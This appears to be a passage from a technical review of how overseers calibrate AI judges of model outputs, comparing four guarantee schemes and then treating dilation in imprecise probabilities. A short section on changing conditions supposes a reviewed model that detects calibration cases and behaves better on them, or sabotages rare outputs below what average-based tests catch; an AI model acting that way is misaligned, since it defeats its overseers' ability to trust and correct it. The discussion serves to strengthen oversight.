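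### Setting the cut-offs

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built such a system for factual questions. One language model answers a question, and a second model, the judge, marks the answer true or false without seeing a reference answer. The user sets α, the highest acceptable error rate among accepted verdicts, and δ, the acceptable risk that the bound on that rate is wrong (0.05 in the main tests). Calibration on labelled cases then has four steps:

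1. Give each verdict an uncertainty score. If the judge puts probability p on "true", the score is the entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when the judge is certain and highest when p is one half.
2. Pick a cut-off, and count the verdicts that score at or below it (m) and the wrong verdicts among them (w).
3. Calculate the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate, which is the 95% quantile of Beta(w + 1, m − w).
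4. Repeat for other cut-offs, and keep the most permissive one whose bound is no higher than α.

Suppose that the 50 audited outputs, 4 of them defective, were the verdicts below one cut-off. The upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.174. The cut-off would therefore pass if α were 0.20 and fail if α were 0.15. (The audit's two-sided interval put the highest error rate at 0.192, because it splits the 5 per cent risk between its two ends.)

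When a verdict's score is above the cut-off, the system runs a web search on the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. The new verdict has its own cut-off, and if its score is above that too, the system abstains. Calibration counts the verdicts accepted before and after the web search together, and chooses the pair of cut-offs that accepts the most while keeping the bound at or below α.

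Nobody reviewed the cases where the judge abstained, although the paper describes abstention as flagging a case for human review. The automated evaluation left these cases out, so the results cover only the accepted verdicts, and the cost and accuracy of handling the rest are unknown.

### What the judges accepted

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad drew 2,000 questions from each of four public collections. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, answered them, and four small judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters marked the answers. For each of the 32 combinations of collection, model and judge, the researchers split the data in half at random 100 times, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. The average error rate among accepted verdicts was at or below α in every combination.

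Coverage, the share of verdicts that a system accepts, varied far more. The table gives the coverage for the largest judge, Qwen3-14B.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B's answers, α = 0.10 | Qwen3-8B's answers, α = 0.20 | Llama's answers, α = 0.10 | Llama's answers, α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| PopQA | 89% | 100% | 4% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 86% | 7% | 53% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 81% | 5% | 51% |

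At an α of 0.05, no judge accepted more than 21 per cent of verdicts on any collection, or more than 1 per cent on Natural Questions.

Web search accounts for much of the coverage. On Natural Questions, with Qwen3-8B as both answerer and judge and an α of 0.20, the system accepted 7 per cent of verdicts without search and 82 per cent with it. The judge's accuracy before any selection rose from 54 to 79 per cent. Some of the gain probably comes from the second prompt, which normally contains the search results. In a control on HotpotQA, coverage was 5 per cent with the first prompt alone, 57 per cent with the second prompt but no search results, and 74 per cent with real results.

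These error rates also depend on how wrong verdicts are identified. In the main tests, the labeller was another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with a reference answer. When the researchers required an exact match of words instead, Qwen3-14B's coverage on Natural Questions at an α of 0.20 fell from 81 to 11 per cent. Exact matching is the worse standard because it fails correct answers that are worded differently. But the drop shows that the bound limits disagreement with the labeller. The labeller's own mistakes, like those of the human reviewers discussed earlier, are not covered by the bound.

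### The cost of trying many cut-offs

The theorem behind the system covers one pair of cut-offs fixed in advance. With 1,000 labelled cases, the search tries up to a million pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts, so it favours pairs that happened to do well on those cases. If 20 unrelated cut-offs all had error rates just above α, each would pass the test about 5 per cent of the time, and at least one would pass about 64 per cent of the time. Neighbouring cut-offs accept nearly the same verdicts, so the risk still grows with the number tried, but more slowly than in this example.

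The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing δ by the number of pairs, which keeps the chance of any bound failing to at most δ. With a million pairs, each bound may fail only once in 20 million calibration sets, so the test is much stricter. If α is 0.20 and a pair accepts 800 verdicts, its error rate can be up to about 18 per cent to pass the uncorrected test, but only about 13 per cent to pass the corrected one.

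When Qwen3-8B was both answerer and judge and α was 0.20, the correction reduced coverage from 82 to 5 per cent on Natural Questions and from 74 to 30 per cent on HotpotQA. The judge's average error rate on both was 18 per cent, which was too high for the corrected test. On PopQA, the error rate was 12 per cent and coverage stayed at 100 per cent. When α was 0.10, the correction removed nearly all coverage on all four collections.

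Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too strict, because it treats overlapping pairs as unrelated, and they use the uncorrected search for their main results. The high coverage figures therefore come from cut-offs that the theorem doesn't guarantee. The average error rates are good evidence that the search does little harm in practice. However, with an average of 0.18 and a spread of 0.01 to 0.02 between splits, some splits may have exceeded 0.20.

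An overseer can avoid most of this penalty by choosing the pair on half of the labelled cases and testing only that pair on the other half, because a single test needs no correction. If the pair accepted 400 of 500 held-out cases, it would pass with an error rate of up to 16 or 17 per cent.

When a judge has only one cut-off, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tests possible cut-offs in a fixed order, from strictest to most permissive, and stops at the first failure. It can test each one at the full δ, because it can only end up with a cut-off whose true error rate is above α if the first such cut-off in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. This method is harder to apply to the search system, because a pair of cut-offs has no single natural order from strict to permissive.

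### Agreement with people

The judges in *Trust or Escalate* choose the better of two responses. The guarantee is that, for at least 1 − δ of calibration sets, the judge should agree with the majority of human annotators on at least 1 − α of the cases it accepts. To measure confidence, the researchers simulate several annotators by prompting the judge repeatedly, each time with a few example choices from a different person, and average the probabilities. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

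The system escalates cases to a stronger model, not to a human. Mistral-7B judges first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, and the system abstains if none is confident enough. Jung and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 random splits, with 500 labelled cases and a δ of 0.1. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90 per cent agreement, the system accepted 55.7 per cent of cases and met the target in 90.8 per cent of splits. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85 per cent, it accepted 63.2 per cent and met the target in 91.0 per cent of splits.

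They also tried choosing the cut-off from the observed error rate, with no allowance for sampling error. On the summaries, GPT-4 with this cut-off accepted slightly more cases, 57.7 per cent, but met the target in only 47.5 per cent of splits. This is direct evidence for using a bound instead of a point estimate. Coverage with the bound was only 2 percentage points lower, although the systems also used different judges.

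The abstained cases were also harder for people. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 81.5 per cent of annotators backed the majority choice in these cases, against 90.2 per cent in accepted ones. An overseer who sends abstained cases to a human reviewer should therefore measure the reviewer's accuracy on those cases, since a random sample would probably overstate it.

In a second system for choosing between two responses, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, replaced the confidence bound with a running total. Each accepted verdict that is right subtracts α from the total, each one that is wrong adds 1 − α, and the cut-off passes if the total is −1 or lower. With 46 right and 4 wrong, the toy audit would just pass at an α of 0.10:

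4 × 0.9 − 46 × 0.1 = −1

The Clopper–Pearson test at the same α would allow only one error in 50. SCOPE can be more lenient because it guarantees only that the error rate is at most α on average over all possible calibration sets. An overseer has only one calibration set and applies the resulting cut-off to every later verdict. If that set happens to contain unusually few errors, the real error rate stays above α until someone recalibrates.

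With the error limit α set at 0.10, SCOPE's average error rates were between 0.097 and 0.099, so many individual splits probably exceeded the limit. SCOPE accepted 25 to 54 per cent of four judges' verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and 59 to 98 per cent on RewardBench, where the judges made fewer errors to begin with. To calculate uncertainty, SCOPE asks the judge twice, with the two responses in opposite orders, and averages the probabilities. A judge that favours whichever response comes first therefore gets a high uncertainty score.

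Choosing the best of many responses is harder, because the judge has to spread its probability over all of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extended the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* to this case by splitting the task in two. The judge's highest-ranked responses form a shortlist, just long enough to contain the human favourite with a probability of at least 1 − α. The system then picks one response from the shortlist if the judge prefers it by a large enough margin, and abstains otherwise. Calibration limits the error rate of this pick to ε, given that the favourite is on the shortlist. The combined guarantee is agreement of at least

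(1 − ε)(1 − α)

which is 0.81 when both are 0.10. The shortlist's guarantee covers all cases, however, and the favourite might be missing more often from the ones the system accepts. The combined guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption, that the shortlist gets no worse as the margin rises. Li and colleagues found support for this in their data, but it isn't a theorem.

When choosing among ten responses without abstaining, the strongest judge agreed with people in only 54 to 60 per cent of cases. The two-stage system met the 0.81 target in more than 90 per cent of splits for each of three judges, while one-stage versions met it in 48 to 79 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the one-stage results to confidence no longer tracking agreement when there are many responses. This is surprising because testing cut-offs in a fixed order stays valid even when confidence predicts agreement poorly,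 which should mainly reduce coverage. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the comparison applied the older method.

| System | Judge's task | Guarantee | Limit on errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | Is an answer correct? | For 95% of calibration sets, for cut-offs fixed in advance | 0.20 | 14–100% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | Which of two responses is better? | For 90% of calibration sets | 0.10 and 0.15 | 56% and 63% |
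| *SCOPE* | Which of two responses is better? | On average over calibration sets | 0.10 | 25–98% |
| *Localize-Then-Decide* | Which of ten responses is best? | For 90% of calibration sets, with an extra assumption | 0.19 | 40–72% |

The systems can't be ranked by their coverage figures, because the tasks, judges and limits all differ. The last row shows the scoring method that did best.

### Choosing α from the payoffs

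When the choice is between releasing an output and escalating it, Γ-maximin also accepts a pass on the basis of an upper bound on error, since it looks only at the lowest plausible q. The difference is in where the limit comes from. Releasing does at least as well as a perfect review when (1 − q)L ≤ k, so the highest acceptable error rate is

α = k/L

An α of 0.20 is therefore right only if a wrong acceptance is five times as bad as a review. With the usual payoffs, L = 9 and k = 0.4, it is 22.5 times as bad, and α should be about 0.044. If the reviewer is right only 90 per cent of the time, α rises to about 0.061.

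The tested judges accept very little at such limits. SCOPE's coverage on MT-Bench was between 2 and 7 per cent at an α of 0.05. A better uncertainty score can help. Badshah and colleagues also trained a small addition to the Qwen3-8B judge to predict whether its verdict was correct. At the same α, this raised coverage on PopQA from zero to 71 per cent, but coverage on the other three collections was still 2 per cent or less.

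A single α also gives both kinds of wrong verdict the same weight. Accepting a wrong pass releases a defect and loses 9, while accepting a wrong flag withholds a sound output and loses the 1 it would have earned. The limit for flags is k/b, or 0.4, the threshold between withholding and escalating from the first section. Suppose a system accepts 900 flags, 18 of them wrong, and 100 passes, 30 of them wrong. Its overall error rate is 4.8 per cent, within an α of 0.05, but only 70 per cent of the passed outputs are sound, so each release loses 2 on average. An overseer should calibrate passes and flags separately, each with its own α.

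### The average verdict and the last one accepted

Even with the right α, a bound on the average error rate is the wrong way to set the cut-off. The average covers all accepted verdicts, including those the judge is most certain about, but setting the cut-off means deciding whether to accept the least certain of them, which is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the chance of error rises steadily from zero for the judge's most certain verdict to one half for its least certain. If the system accepts the most certain 80 per cent, the average error rate is 0.20, but the last verdict accepted has a 0.40 chance of error. If a wrong acceptance costs as much as five reviews, the overseer should stop at 40 per cent, where the last verdict has a 0.20 chance of error and the average is 0.10. At 80 per cent, the errors cost exactly as much as the system saves on reviews. A bound of k/L (here 0.20) on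 the average error rate therefore ensures only that the system does no worse than sending everything to a perfect reviewer.

The published results show the same effect. The table uses the figures for Qwen3-14B judging Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, and assumes that a wrong acceptance is as bad as five reviews. The illustrative saving is the number of accepted verdicts minus five times the number of wrong acceptances.

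| α | Accepted, per 100 verdicts | Error rate among them | Saving, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 56 | 0.13 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 81 | 0.18 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 99 | 0.22 | −10 |

Setting α to 0.15 saves more than twice as much as setting it to 0.20, the value the payoffs imply. Raising α from 0.15 to 0.20 adds 25 accepted verdicts, and about 7 of them are wrong, an error rate of roughly 29 per cent, which is well above the break-even rate of 20 per cent.

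An overseer can choose the cut-off by this kind of calculation instead of by a fixed α, and use the upper bound on the error rate to estimate the saving cautiously. Bounding the error rate in a narrow band just inside the cut-off would show more directly where to set it, but the band contains few labelled cases, so its bound will be loose.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* goes further by giving each case its own bounds, in this case for image classifiers. It builds a credal set for each new image from the training images that most resemble it, and the set is wider when there are fewer similar images. It then applies Γ-maximin, but counts only the part of each loss above a threshold, so the choice guards against the largest losses instead of the average loss. On distorted images of tissue samples, the method did as well as or better than the methods it was compared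 with on the worst losses, and lost little average performance.

A simulated driving task in the same paper shows what the credal set adds. A short route has a better expected payoff than a safe detour but leads to a crash on about 27 per cent of drives. One agent tried to limit its worst losses but relied on a single best estimate of the crash probability. When its data contained no crashes, that estimate was zero, so it took the short route. The agent with a credal set never crashed, however little data it had. An overseer who relies on a single best estimate and has seen no defects in a short record would likewise estimate the defect rate as zero. The researchers didn't test the method on AI judges, and they leave open whether its sets can carry formal guarantees like those of the four judge systems.

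### When conditions change

All four guarantees assume that the labelled cases and the later ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they differ only by chance. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* states that the system must be recalibrated whenever the task, the judge or the model under review changes. On PopQA, with search, its Qwen3-14B judge correctly assessed 88 per cent of Qwen3-8B's answers but only 77 per cent of Llama's. At an α of 0.20, the system accepted every verdict on Qwen3-8B's answers. If an overseer switched from Qwen3-8B to Llama and kept the same cut-offs, the system would probably still accept nearly every verdict, and about 23 per cent of them would be wrong.

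Smaller changes may do less harm. The researchers repeated the searches for two of the collections three months later. Many of the search results had changed, but the error rates under the old cut-offs stayed below α. Jung and colleagues randomly divided the models in Chatbot Arena into two groups, calibrated on one and tested on the other. The system still met its targets in more than 90 per cent of runs, with slightly lower coverage. But random division makes the groups broadly similar, so this test is easier than one on a new, more capable model.

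The guarantees also don't limit the error rate within particular groups of cases. If 5 per cent of accepted verdicts concern medical questions and 40 per cent of those are wrong, these errors add only 2 percentage points to the overall error rate. An overseer who cares about medical questions has to label enough of them to calculate a separate bound, and tolerate lower coverage on them.

The SCOPE paper lists "strategic model behaviors" among the things that may weaken its guarantee. If the model under review can detect the labelled cases and performs better on them, a larger calibration set only narrows the interval around the wrong error rate. The best protection is probably to draw the labelled cases at random from outputs the model has already produced in real use, so that it can't behave differently on the ones chosen for checking.

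Even then, an average can hide rare, deliberate failures. A model that sabotages one output in 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the error rate, too little to affect any of the tests described here. But if each sabotaged output costs as much as 1,000 reviews, and a reviewer would reliably catch it, the expected damage from accepting an output equals the cost of reviewing it.

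## Dilation: how learning more can widen the bounds

An error rate averaged over all of an evaluator's accepted verdicts does not determine how often the evaluator errs on any one kind of case. An overseer's bounds on q may therefore widen when the overseer learns what kind of case an output is. Sometimes the bounds widen whichever kind it turns out to be, and this is called dilation.

More exactly, an observation dilates an event if every possible result would lower the event's lower probability and raise its upper probability. For an event E, and for each possible result H of the observation,

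lower P(E | H) < lower P(E) ≤ upper P(E) < upper P(E | H)

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, describe a 1993 paper by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman as the first systematic study of the effect.

A single probability distribution never produces dilation. As Gong and Meng (2017) point out in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, if one result would raise the probability of an event, another must lower it. This is because the original probability is a weighted average of the probabilities after each result. The same is true of each distribution in a credal set, but the lowest probability after one result and the lowest after another can come from different distributions, so both can be below the original lower bound.

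### Two tosses of one coin

The standard example, which Pedersen and Wheeler trace to Walley, uses a fair coin. Someone tosses it twice, and the second toss may depend on how the first landed. An observer has no idea how strong this dependence is or whether it makes the tosses more likely to match or to differ. Each toss lands heads with probability exactly 1/2. The probability of two heads can be anything from 0, if the second toss always lands opposite to the first, to 1/2, if it always lands the same way.

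The observer now sees the second toss land heads. The probability that the first toss also landed heads is the probability of two heads divided by 1/2, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the second toss lands tails, a similar calculation gives the same range. Either way, the observer goes from an exact probability of 1/2 for the first toss to no information about it.

Pedersen and Wheeler explain this with the two extreme hypotheses, that the tosses always match and that they always differ. Both give the first toss an even chance of heads. Once the second toss lands heads, the first was certainly heads under the matching hypothesis and certainly tails under the other. The observer doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so they can't infer the first toss from the second.

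### An audit that pools two task types

Suppose a very large audit has established that q is 0.97 for outputs the evaluator passes. Half of these outputs are bug fixes and half are new features, but the auditors didn't record which were which. An overseer who knows only the audit result releases every passed output, since 0.97 is above the threshold of 0.956. Then the overseer sees that the next output is a bug fix.

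The accuracies for the two task types must average 0.97, so they add up to 1.94. Neither can be above 1, so neither can be below 0.94. The overseer's q therefore widens from exactly 0.97 to [0.94, 1]. It would have widened to the same interval if the output had been a new feature.

The calculation works for any group of outputs. The lowest possible accuracy occurs when all the defects, 3 per cent of the total, fall in that group. If the group makes up a share w of the passed outputs, its accuracy is at least

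1 − 0.03/w

or at least 0 if w is below 0.03. The highest possible accuracy is 1, provided that the outputs outside the group are numerous enough to contain all the defects.

With the usual payoffs and a perfect reviewer, an output with q in [0.94, 1] has a lower expectation of 0.40 if released and 0.54 if escalated. Γ-maximin therefore switches from release to escalation for both task types. E-admissibility and interval dominance allow either response, because releasing is best when q is 1 and escalating is best when q is 0.94.

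The two worst cases behind the switch cannot both be true. If only 94 per cent of bug fixes are sound, every new feature must be sound, and vice versa. An overseer who sends both types to a reviewer acts as if accuracy were 0.94 for each, although the audit has ruled out an average of 0.94. Γ-maximin uses a different split of the defects for each task type here, just as it used a different q for each option in the earlier choice between following and reversing a verdict.

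### A warning signal that nobody has validated

Now suppose the developer adds a warning signal, such as a small classifier that looks for unusual code. It fires on 4 per cent of passed outputs, and nobody has compared its warnings with labelled cases. If it fires on every defective output, three in four warnings are correct, and q after a warning is 1 − 0.03/0.04, or 0.25. If it fires only on sound outputs, q after a warning is 1. So q lies in [0.25, 1] after a warning. When the signal is silent, w is 0.96 and q lies in [0.969, 1]. Both intervals contain 0.97 in their interior, so the signal dilates q, although the silent case is hardly different from before.

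| What the overseer knows about a passed output | q | Γ-maximin | E-admissibility and interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pooled audit result | 0.97 | Release | Release |
| Its task type, whichever it is | [0.94, 1] | Escalate | Release or escalate |
| The signal fired | [0.25, 1] | Withhold | Any of the three |
| The signal stayed silent | [0.969, 1] | Release | Release |

After a warning, the lower expectation is −6.5 for releasing the output and −0.15 for escalating it, so an overseer who uses Γ-maximin withholds it without asking a human. An overseer who instead uses E-admissibility and sends ties to a reviewer would do at most 0.15 worse than withholding, and could do 0.6 better.

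The overseer may be confident that the signal fires on defective outputs at least as often as on sound ones. In that case, q lies in [0.25, 0.97] after a warning and in [0.97, 1] after silence. This is not strictly dilation, because neither interval extends both below and above 0.97. But Γ-maximin still withholds the output after a warning, since the lower bound is still 0.25. Labels could raise that bound, either by showing that some of the outputs on which the signal fires are sound or by finding defects among those on which it is silent. Since the audit fixes the total number of defects, a defect rate of 2 per cent among the silent cases would put q after a warning at 0.73.

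Knowing the direction is more useful in the task-type example. If the overseer knows that the evaluator is at least as accurate on bug fixes as on new features, q is in [0.97, 1] for bug fixes and [0.94, 0.97] for new features. Under Γ-maximin, the overseer then releases the bug fixes and escalates only the new features, which halves the number of reviews.

### Widening by a labelled check

An ordinary labelled check can also widen the bounds whatever it shows, but for a different reason. Suppose that a vendor claims an accuracy of 0.9 for a new evaluator. The overseer accepts this as a best guess, but doesn't know whether it deserves as much weight as 100 labelled checks or as little as one. For a prior with mean 0.9 and a weight of s checks, the probability that the next output is sound, after x sound outputs in n checks, is

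0.9 + (x − 0.9n) / (n + s)

Before any checks, this is 0.9 for every s. After one sound output, it is 0.950 if s is 1 and 0.901 if s is 100. After one defective output, it is 0.450 if s is 1 and 0.891 if s is 100. A single check therefore replaces an exact 0.9 with [0.901, 0.950] or [0.450, 0.891].

Both intervals are wider than before, but neither contains 0.9, so this isn't dilation. The overseer knows that a sound output raises q and a defective one lowers it, but not by how much. With the usual payoffs, the decision is still to escalate, because every value in both intervals lies in the escalation range, between 0.4 and 0.956.

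A labelled check can't cause dilation if every distribution in the credal set treats the outputs as independent draws with the same unknown accuracy. Under any such distribution, observing a sound output never lowers the probability that the next one is sound. The lower bound therefore can't fall after a sound output, but dilation requires it to fall after every result.

The widening also disappears as labels accumulate. If 46 of the next 50 outputs are sound, weights from 1 to 100 give an interval of [0.907, 0.920], much narrower than the one after a single check. The interval is widest when the labels conflict with the original guess, because the estimate then depends more on how much weight the overseer gives that guess.

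If the weight is fixed, labelled checks always narrow the interval. The imprecise Dirichlet model, for example, varies the prior mean but keeps one weight, s, so the width of its interval depends on the number of checks, not on their results. With s at 2, a fifty-first check after the original audit moves the bounds from [0.885, 0.923] to [0.887, 0.925] if the output is sound, or to [0.868, 0.906] if it is defective. Either way, the width falls from 0.0385 to 0.0377.

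Neither new interval lies inside the old one. Gong and Meng prove that if the overseer updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, the new bounds cannot lie strictly inside the old ones for every possible result of an observation. If they did, the overseer could have ruled out some values of q before making the observation.

### Distention

Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, study a related effect on the whole credal set instead of the bounds on one event. They define the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. The diameter of a credal set is the largest distance between any two of its members (or the least upper bound of these distances, if there is no largest). An observation distends the set if every possible result would increase its diameter.

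Dilation and distention can occur together, but neither implies the other. The task-type example has dilation without distention, because the diameter is 0.06 both before and after the overseer learns the type. Stewart and Nielsen give an example of distention without dilation, using two distributions over four states whose probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.1. One observation increases this maximum difference to 0.167 or 0.107, depending on the result, yet no observation dilates any event.

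The labelled check widens the bounds on the next output after either result, but it does not cause distention if the credal set covers only the checked output and the next one. This is because the diameter also covers events that involve the check itself. Before the check, every prior gives each output a 0.9 chance of being sound, but the priors differ on how likely the two outputs are to be alike. That probability is 0.910 if the prior has the weight of one check and 0.822 if it has the weight of 100, so the diameter is about 0.088. It falls to 0.049 if the checked output is sound and rises to 0.441 if it is defective.

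The diameter can't rise in both cases here. All the priors give the check a 0.9 chance of finding a sound output, so the original diameter is the weighted average of the later ones, 0.9 × 0.049 + 0.1 × 0.441. An overseer deciding about a single output needs only the bounds on q. The diameter is more useful to someone who wants to answer many questions from the same evidence, as in the inquiries Stewart and Nielsen have in mind.

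### When dilation occurs

Seidenfeld and Wasserman's 1993 theorems explain dilation in terms of correlation. Under a given distribution, an event E and a result H are positively correlated if P(E and H) is greater than P(E) × P(H), negatively correlated if it is smaller, and independent if the two are equal. Pedersen and Wheeler restate the theorems as two necessary conditions and one sufficient condition for dilation.

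If an observation dilates E, then for each result H, E and H are negatively correlated under any distribution that gives E its lowest probability after H, and positively correlated under any that gives E its highest. If the credal set is closed and convex, it also includes a distribution under which E and H are independent. In the task-type example, this is the distribution with an accuracy of 0.97 for both types. In the warning-signal example, it is the one in which the signal is pure noise.

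A sufficient condition for dilation is that each result is negatively correlated with E under some distribution that gives E its lowest original probability, and positively correlated with E under some distribution that gives E its highest original probability.

When the event's original probability is exact, every distribution in the set gives it that same probability. The theorems then reduce to a simple test for an observation with two possible results. The observation dilates the event exactly when the evidence allows both a positive and a negative correlation between the observation and the event. Knowing that the two are independent, or knowing the direction of their correlation, therefore rules out dilation. The direction is known, for example, when a signal is known to fire on defective outputs at least as often as on sound ones.

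The test no longer works when q starts as an interval. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed a general version, under which dilation occurs exactly when, for every result, all distributions that come close to the lowest probability after the result have a negative correlation and all that come close to the highest have a positive one. *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) shows that this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

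Their counterexample uses two distributions and all mixtures of them. The event's probability starts in [0.25, 0.625]. After one result it lies in [0.056, 0.923], and after the other in [0.273, 0.833]. Pedersen and Wheeler's condition holds, and the interval widens both times. But 0.273 is above the original lower bound of 0.25, so there is no dilation. A negative correlation means only that the result lowers the event's probability under that particular distribution, whereas dilation requires the probability to fall below the lowest value that any distribution in the set originally gave.

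Nielsen and Stewart trace the error to one step of the proof. That step finds a distribution with the right probability before the observation, but the argument needs one with the right probability after it. They also refute a revised version from 2015. The error does not affect the 1993 theorems. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already published, in 1994, a correct necessary and sufficient condition for observations with two results. An overseer whose audit gives only an interval for q can still check for dilation by calculating the bounds after each result.

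### Credal sets that are prone or immune to dilation

Some ways of constructing a credal set make dilation likely. One is the contaminated class, in which a small fraction ε of cases follow an unknown distribution and the rest follow a reference distribution. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that, under the reference distribution, q = 0.97 and the warning signal is pure noise. After a warning, the bounds on q widen from about [0.960, 0.970] to about [0.774, 0.976].

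The bounds widen because the signal could fire on all of the unknown 1 per cent of cases, which would then make up about a fifth of the cases where it fires. If it stays silent on all of them, they make up slightly more than 1 per cent of the silent cases, so the bounds widen after silence too, though only in the fourth decimal place. A contaminated class produces dilation in this way whenever the reference distribution makes a signal independent of soundness. More data need not remove the problem, since *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation also appears in the limit in certain robust Bayesian models.

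Dilation can't occur with a density-ratio class, which includes every distribution that changes the relative probabilities of any two outcomes by at most a factor K from a reference distribution. The odds of any event therefore range from 1/K to K times its reference odds. This remains true after any observation, once the reference odds are updated. On a log-odds scale, the interval may move but keeps the same width, so the new interval can't strictly contain the old one.

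For example, suppose K = 2 and the reference distribution has an accuracy of 0.96 for bug fixes and 0.98 for new features. The original interval for q is [0.942, 0.985]. It becomes [0.923, 0.980] for a bug fix and [0.961, 0.990] for a new feature. An overseer could use such a class to avoid dilation, but only by assuming that the true odds for each task type are within a factor of two of the reference odds. The pooled audit provides no evidence for this assumption. The audit is consistent with a task type having no defects at all, which a density-ratio class with this reference distribution excludes for any finite K.

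### Is dilation a defect?

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe dilation as a uniform loss of precision. They note that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth acquiring before a final decision. Some philosophers take dilation itself as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities, which is a separate question from whether an overseer should ever refuse free information.

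The philosopher Roger White made this argument in 2010 with two coins, one fair and one with an unknown bias. Someone tosses both and truthfully announces whether they landed the same way. If β is the probability that the biased coin lands heads, the probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes β after a match and 1 − β after a mismatch. Because β is unknown, the probability for the fair coin dilates from 1/2 to almost the whole range from 0 to 1. White considers this absurd, since it is hard to see how learning that the fair coin matched a coin of unknown bias could be a reason to give up the known chance of 1/2.

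James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities, replied in 2011 that the announcement is highly relevant evidence. If the other coin nearly always lands heads, a match is strong evidence that the fair coin landed heads, and if it nearly always lands tails, a match is strong evidence of tails. He sees no justification for treating the fair coin and the announcement as independent.

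Pedersen and Wheeler agree with Joyce that the announcement and the fair coin's result are dependent, but argue that a consistent model can still keep the probability of heads at 1/2 after the announcement, as White wants. With a single distribution, two events are independent exactly when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. With a credal set, these are different conditions, and learning one event can leave the probability of the other unchanged even when the reverse is not true.

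They therefore distinguish between proper and improper dilation. Proper dilation occurs when a model correctly represents what a person knows about how the events are related, and it indicates a possible dependence that the evidence has not excluded. Improper dilation occurs when the model omits something the person knows. Suppose the overseer sorts outputs by whether a randomly assigned ticket number is odd or even. The pooled audit again gives [0.94, 1] for each group, but the overseer knows that ticket numbers are unrelated to defects and so should keep q at 0.97. The dilation in the task-type example is proper because task types often do differ in difficulty.

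Pedersen and Wheeler use a betting argument to defend keeping the probability at 1/2 in White's example. Whenever the coins match, a player bets at even odds on how the fair coin landed. If the player tosses another fair coin to decide what to call, the expected loss is zero whatever the bias. But if the player always calls heads and the opponent knows this, the opponent can choose a coin that favours tails and win steadily. Someone whose probability was 1/2 would expect to do equally well by always calling heads, so the argument supports tossing a coin more than it supports keeping the probability at 1/2.

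Dilation seems less strange in an example from Gong and Meng. Two patients enter a clinical trial, and a random draw decides which of two treatments each receives. Before the draw, the chance that the first patient will improve more than the second is 1/2, by symmetry. After the draw, that chance depends on which treatment works better, which nobody knows yet. The 1/2 came from the randomisation, so it no longer applies after the draw.

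The critics' complaint becomes more serious as the number of possible observations grows. If the outputs came from 25 equally common task types, each type would have a share of 0.04 and an accuracy anywhere in [0.25, 1], the same interval as after a warning. Γ-maximin would withhold every output, even though the overseer knows that 97 per cent are sound. Pedersen and Wheeler's distinction doesn't solve this, because the overseer may have good reason to suspect that each type matters.

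The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed using the most precise estimate available. The overseer would then keep q at 0.97 until there were labels for a particular type. This policy prevents dilation, but Pedersen and Wheeler point out that it conflicts with Bayesian updating. It would also lead the overseer to ignore the warning signal and release outputs even though three in four of them might be defective. The policy seems reasonable when a feature probably has little to do with defects, but reckless when the feature is a signal designed to find them.

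### Changing the updating rule

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two general strategies for avoiding dilation. One is to restrict which credal sets count as reasonable, as an overseer would by adopting a density-ratio class. The other is to change how people update a credal set. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, propose that people also assign degrees of confidence to the distributions in the set.

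The calculations so far use the generalised Bayes rule, which updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and reports the lowest and highest results. Gong and Meng compare it with two alternatives. Dempster's rule calculates the upper probability of E after H as

highest P(E and H) / highest P(H)

and the geometric rule calculates the lower probability as

lowest P(E and H) / lowest P(H)

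Each rule gets its other bound from the corresponding bound for the opposite event. The numerator and denominator of each fraction can come from different distributions, which the generalised Bayes rule doesn't allow.

The three rules give different answers to the three prisoners problem. One of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, will receive parole, and each has a 1/3 chance. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. The guard, who can't lie, names B. If A is the one with parole, the guard could have named either B or C. Let δ be the unknown probability that the guard names B in that case. The probability that A will live is then

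δ / (1 + δ)

which can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

The generalised Bayes rule gives [0, 1/2], and it would give the same interval if the guard had named C, so either answer dilates A's initial probability of 1/3. Dempster's rule gives 1/2 whichever name A hears, and the geometric rule gives 0. These precise answers are worse than dilation because they lead to what Gong and Meng call sure loss. Under Dempster's rule, A would be willing to sell, for 0.35, a ticket that pays 1 if A lives, and then buy it back for 0.49 after the guard answers. A would lose 0.14 whatever the guard said and whoever received parole.

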